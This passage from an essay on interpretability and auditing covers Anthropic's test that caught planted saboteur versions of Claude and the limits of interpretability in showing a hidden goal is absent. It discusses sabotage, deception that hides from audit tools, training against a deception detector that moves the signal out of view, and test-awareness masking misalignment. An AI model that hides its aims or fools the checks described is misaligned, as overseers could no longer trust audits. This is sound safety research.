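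One remedy is to include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations and role-plays with the five models. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models using the results.

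Bowman classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear examples for the other two, including statements of intent, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

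This was a test of behavioural auditing, and it was easy because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. But it shows that an audit can distinguish models that sabotage from models that don't when the auditor does not know which is which. A similar test of interpretability would give analysts several models, some with no planted objective, and count how often they reported an objective that wasn't there. Published comparisons of tools that examine a model's internals mostly measure how often auditors find something, and much less often measure false positives.

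Similar audits preceded the release of several Claude models, from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic's 2025 account of its auditing agents reports that both the investigator, which used interpretability tools, and a separate agent that only held conversations found notable behaviours in real models. The assessment published with Claude 4 describes the conversational agent's findings in detail, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 left talking to each other long enough very often began to express spiritual joy. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a real discovery about a released model, but it required no internal analysis.

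### Planted aims and natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief, narrow training, while an objective that arises naturally would presumably develop over the whole course of training. In 2023 Casper and colleagues warned that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations and may be much easier to find than real bugs. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, citing evidence that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations.

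Zhong and colleagues reply that this is why a failure on planted flaws is informative, since a method that struggles with an easy case is unlikely to solve a hard one. That would be a strong argument if planted flaws were always easier to find, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they are. Narrow training can also damage a model, which can make its internals harder to read.

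They retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with the same rules but a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had scored about 86% as well as the unmodified model in general conversation, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from that model's. Retraining largely fixed both problems. In the models that recovered the most general ability, the logit lens also tended to become more useful for finding the rule. The measures of model quality explained about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved.

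Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 versions of another small model with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens worked better on versions that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small, with only three quirks across the 19 versions, and the correlation does not show that damage caused the failures. Still, some of the logit lens's poor results may come from how researchers made the test models. The same could be true of other tools, though most of the evidence so far is about the logit lens.

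To make test models more realistic, Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

At q = 1, the model has the full planted behaviour and all the damage. Lower values restore its normal abilities but weaken the behaviour, so the researchers look for a value that keeps enough of both. They also planted biases that a medical model might acquire, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. A realistic bias in an undamaged model is a fairer test, but the researchers still chose the bias and added it through extra training.

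Some flaws fall between planted and natural. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow problematic task makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after such training. They first selected the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had changed most, which narrowed the search from the whole model to a short list. This is a practical form of the model diffing that the Clarity team had in mind. The researchers had not designed the broad misbehaviour, but they knew when it began and had a copy of the model from before.

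## Whether looking inside can show that a goal is absent

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know that it has no harmful goal, not just that nobody has found one. An analyst can show that a model has a goal by finding one good circuit that connects a representation to the model's choices, along with evidence that the circuit is strong enough to affect them. But to rule the goal out, she has to account for everything in the network that could affect those choices, including parts nobody has labelled.

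The Alignment Research Center's essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the difference with the Clarity team's curve detectors. Suppose someone wants to use the weights between an early and a late curve detector to guarantee how the late one responds. The late detector also has other inputs. If the early detector contributes 4 and an unexamined neuron always contributes −4 at the same time, the late detector stays inactive, even though the circuit diagram is correct. The guarantee would therefore require proving that the network contains no such "anti-early curve detector". Circuits researchers usually assume that it doesn't, which is reasonable in vision research, but an auditor would need to establish that.

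Short of proof, a clean audit is still evidence. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden aim before the audit, and d the chance that the audit would catch it. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden aim is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Chance that the audit catches an aim | Chance of an aim after a clean result |
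|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows the detection rate d for a goal that arose without being planted. Success rates on planted flaws are the closest thing to an estimate. If the tools can't detect the kind of goal a model has, a clean result is no evidence that the goal is absent.

### The unexplained 5%

In an online discussion of *Zoom In* in 2020, one reader worried that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid a mesa-optimizer or deception. Even a much smaller unexplained share could leave room for a lot of computation. In a model with 100 billion parameters, an analyst who understood 99.9% would still have 100 million left, enough for 2,000 circuits the size of the Clarity team's 50,000-parameter curve circuit.

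Hubinger replied that something as important as an optimizer was unlikely to end up in the unexplained part by chance. He thought this would happen only if the model actively obscured its own workings, for example by influencing how training changed it. Developers could prevent this by using their partial understanding early in training to push the model away from deception, so that it never became deceptive and had no reason to obscure anything. He suggested enforcing a simple condition that rules deception out, such as the model caring only about its immediate output. He presented the claim about obfuscation as a hypothesis. He also acknowledged that the model might overfit to the tools, but expected this to be much easier to handle than deliberate concealment.

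The original commenter was not convinced that important computations are readable by default. Research on adversarial examples suggests that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. A recurrent network might also implement a simple state machine in a way that is hard to unravel, even without any attempt to hide it. It was unclear whether this happens only to small details or also to large parts of a computation.

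The CoinRun agent offers some support for the second possibility. It kept much of its ability to avoid buzzsaws after researchers removed the clearest buzzsaw feature, and nothing suggests that it was hiding the rest. Another participant in the 2020 discussion gave a reason for more optimism. Some computations, such as those that scramble data for encryption, have no readable structure, but trained networks learn from a world full of trees and cars and should reflect its structure. This argument applies better to how a network represents the world than to its goals, because training data may determine what a coin looks like without determining what an agent does about it.

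Hubinger's plan also depends on the tools detecting deception early. Training can only penalize deception that the tools detect, so it will not discourage deception that starts to form in the unexplained part of the model.

### A readable copy with the same accuracy

Goh's standard of faithfulness is a readable network that can replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. An analyst can use this standard to test whether she has explained enough. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Goh allowed researchers to round the weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy, but he was not interested in rough approximations.

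This is a demanding test of whether researchers know how a network does its job. It is much weaker as a test for rare behaviour. Suppose that the original network misbehaves on one input in a million and the readable copy never does. The two networks' average accuracy can differ by at most

1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 percentage points

The standard ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs. The chance that a random set of this size includes even one of the critical inputs is

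1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 4.9%

so about 95% of the time the two networks would receive exactly the same score. The analyst would have met Goh's standard and missed the behaviour, perhaps after deleting the very weights that produced it. To have a 95% chance of including one such input, she would need about three million. A service that answered 100 million requests a day, with inputs of the same kind, would meet about 100 of them daily. If the trigger is something that never occurs in testing, such as a date after the model's release, no number of ordinary test inputs will reveal it.

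Requiring a readable copy to give the same output as the original on every input would close this gap, but nobody can check every possible image or conversation. One participant in the 2020 discussion suggested running the copy instead and discarding the original. This would remove whatever was hidden in the unexplained 5%, along with whatever performance that 5% had provided.

The idea came up again in 2025, in the comments on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where one commenter proposed it for a model that researchers understood to 99.9%. A reply estimated that existing explanations account for more like 20% to 50%, and only of the tiny parts of a model they address. Another objected that a copy built from learned features could carry over hidden content, either in the exact activation values or in features that don't quite match their labels. Even if each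 piece made sense, a long list of small rules could combine in ways no one had foreseen.

Running the copy would still help, because the developer would no longer have to prove anything about the original. But she would need to understand the whole copy, and it would have to be good enough to use.

### Stricter tests of an explanation

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a network's behaviour. The explanation has to specify which parts of the network matter for that behaviour and what information each part carries. The researcher then runs the network while replacing activations with ones recorded on other inputs, chosen so that the replacements should make no difference if the explanation is right.

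Researchers can test an explanation of the circuit that chooses between single and double quotation marks by swapping activations between programs. They can replace the activation that distinguishes the two marks with one from any other program that uses the same mark, and replace activations outside the circuit with ones from any program. If the model then predicts the wrong mark, the explanation has left something out. This test is harder to pass than one that freezes the rest of the network at its average activations, because the swapped activations carry real but irrelevant signals, and a component the explanation missed is likely to respond to them.

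Researchers often express the result as a percentage of the loss recovered. *Interpretability Science* gives the formula, which compares the scrubbed model with the original and with a random baseline:

(L(scrubbed) − L(baseline)) / (L(original) − L(baseline)) × 100%

If the original model has a loss of 2.0, the baseline 5.0 and the scrubbed model 2.9, the score is 70%. The method's developers warn that this percentage, which can be negative or exceed 100%, is "not very meaningful as a fraction", so a score of 70% does not mean that the researcher understands 70% of the behaviour. Loss is also an average, like accuracy, so if the explanation omits a behaviour that adds 10 to the loss on one input in a million, the average changes by only 0.00001.

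Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every current technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, includes his own team's circuits in this assessment. Those circuits passed a weaker test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training data. An earlier, well-known study of a language-model circuit used averages from the task alone, which made its test somewhat easier to pass. Neither test amounts to full causal scrubbing.

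*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, questions whether these circuits match what the full model does. A set of nodes that does the task with the rest of the model frozen might do it differently from the complete model, in which case the circuit would correctly describe the partly frozen network but not the model people use.

A mathematical proof would remove the dependence on test data. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports proofs of minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of K numbers. The crudest proof runs the model on every possible input. A computer can do this for four numbers from 0 to 63, which give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, but not for twenty such numbers, which give about 10³⁶. A shorter proof must use knowledge of the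 mechanism to cover many inputs at once. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the proofs' length and how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the actual accuracy. These comparisons provide a way to measure understanding, because someone who has misread the mechanism cannot use that misreading to prove a good bound.

According to Jason Gross's slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the main remaining obstacle is unstructured noise, the small leftover effects that fit no pattern. Suppose a model has 1,000 of these effects, each able to change its output by at most 0.01. If they are independent, they will usually add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all change the output in the same direction and add up to 10. The guarantee can therefore become useless even though the model works well and its main mechanism is clear.

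These proofs also concern a task with an obvious right answer. Even there, a guarantee of 99.9999% accuracy over 16.8 million inputs would allow 16 mistakes. Proving that a language model has no harmful goal would first require a mathematically precise definition of a harmful goal, and the definition of an optimizer is still in dispute. Gross wants proofs for a more practical reason. If AI systems begin to produce large numbers of explanations of other AI systems, people will need a way to check those explanations without trusting whatever produced them.

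### Tools that a model might learn to satisfy

Olah argued for auditing on the condition that the model is not trying to deceive the tools. An ordinary mistake, such as a classifier's reliance on the background, does not change when someone looks for it, but a model that knew about the tools and was trying to pass the audit might arrange its computation so that they showed nothing wrong. The condition is hard to check because a model that successfully deceived the tools would produce the same clean result as one that was not trying to deceive them.

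The same thing can happen without the model intending it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which Olah wrote with colleagues, warns that training on feedback about a model's reasoning "may lead to the model fooling us". Suppose that developers add a penalty whenever a feature labelled "deception" is active. Training can lower the penalty equally well by making the model honest or by moving the same information to a direction that the tool does not read, and it will tend to make whichever change is easier.

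How developers use a tool therefore matters. If they use it only to audit finished models, it affects only which model they keep. If they calculate a penalty from it at every training step, any of millions of updates could exploit a weakness in it. A commenter on Gao's essay places a third practice between these two, in which developers use the tool to compare training methods but never train against it directly. Hubinger's 2020 plan requires training against the tool, which is the riskiest of these uses, so developers would need a second tool, kept out of training, to check whether the plan had worked.

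Problems can go unnoticed in many places, even in an honest model. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each affect one output slightly, and calls the usual ways of summarizing them "extremely lossy". Olah hoped eventually to turn a network into readable code, but programmers regularly miss flaws in code they can read in full. In the comments on Hubinger's post about Olah's views, Ben Pace pointed out that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase that wasn't designed with security in mind.

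### How much understanding is enough

Amodei compares testing a model for deceit through its behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. His long-term aim is a scan with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would achieve this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

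He thinks the work can be useful without complete success, and the arithmetic supports this. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% cuts the risk that remains after a clean audit to about a fifth of what it was. But a tool that detects most problems does not show that a model is free of the others, which may include the aims that are hardest to see.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now expects no current approach to achieve that for a system far more intelligent than people. He thinks that advocates of interpretability hold behavioural tests to a standard that their own methods do not meet. Those methods make errors, researchers have no known answer to check the results against, and an analyst who finds no deception circuit cannot tell whether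 she missed one. He asks whether she would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out. In an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that he no longer expects anything to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, with the exception of what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, which he does not feel able to predict.

His alternative is to combine many imperfect methods. If two checks each miss 30% of hidden aims and their errors are independent, together they miss 9%. If they fail on the same models, the second adds nothing. On this view, interpretability is valuable because it should fail in different cases from behavioural tests. That is an empirical question, and a model that understood both kinds of test could defeat both.

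Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar position from its own results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, though it does not rule out success with more time. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the errors of sparse autoencoders without learning how a given level of error affected their usefulness. It now chooses tasks where success would clearly matter for safety, and uses whatever method works. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests, the model's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The edit corrected a false impression that a problem was absent, without requiring an account of the whole model. The correction was only partial, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

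Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard AI models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billionth as much. They argue that such an explanation loses the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise. They also point to interpretability's poor record. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. In another, researchers worked for months on one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model and found that it explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

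The point about unusual cases is a good reason to distrust a clean summary. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to find and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, but the point applies just as much to that approach. Such a pattern is also a summary, and it could miss an unusual form of dishonesty.

Gao still wants to understand networks completely, though he admits this may be impossible. He compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to carry over to future models better than the method itself. He thinks the scores of zero leave plenty of room for measurable progress, and that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable GPT-1.

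One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Networks also compensate for damage. If removing a component that contributes 3 to an output makes others contribute 2.5 more, the output falls by only 0.5, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the component is unimportant. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked what would follow if researchers could explain a model on each small region of its inputs but never as a whole. Attribution graphs are already limited in this way, because each one covers a single prompt. A set of them could rule out a goal only if it covered every situation in which the goal might matter.

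Some critics of the pragmatic approach would rather keep trying for full understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on practical tasks, only work that wins those comparisons will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This matters more for showing that a goal is absent than for finding one. A tool can find a goal without anyone knowing quite why it works, but people can't trust it when it finds nothing unless they know what it would have missed.

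Complete accounts are still rare, even for very small networks. AlgZoo, announced in January 2026, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have not yet interpreted. The Clarity team could describe its much larger curve circuit in a few sentences, partly because the description did not have to be complete.
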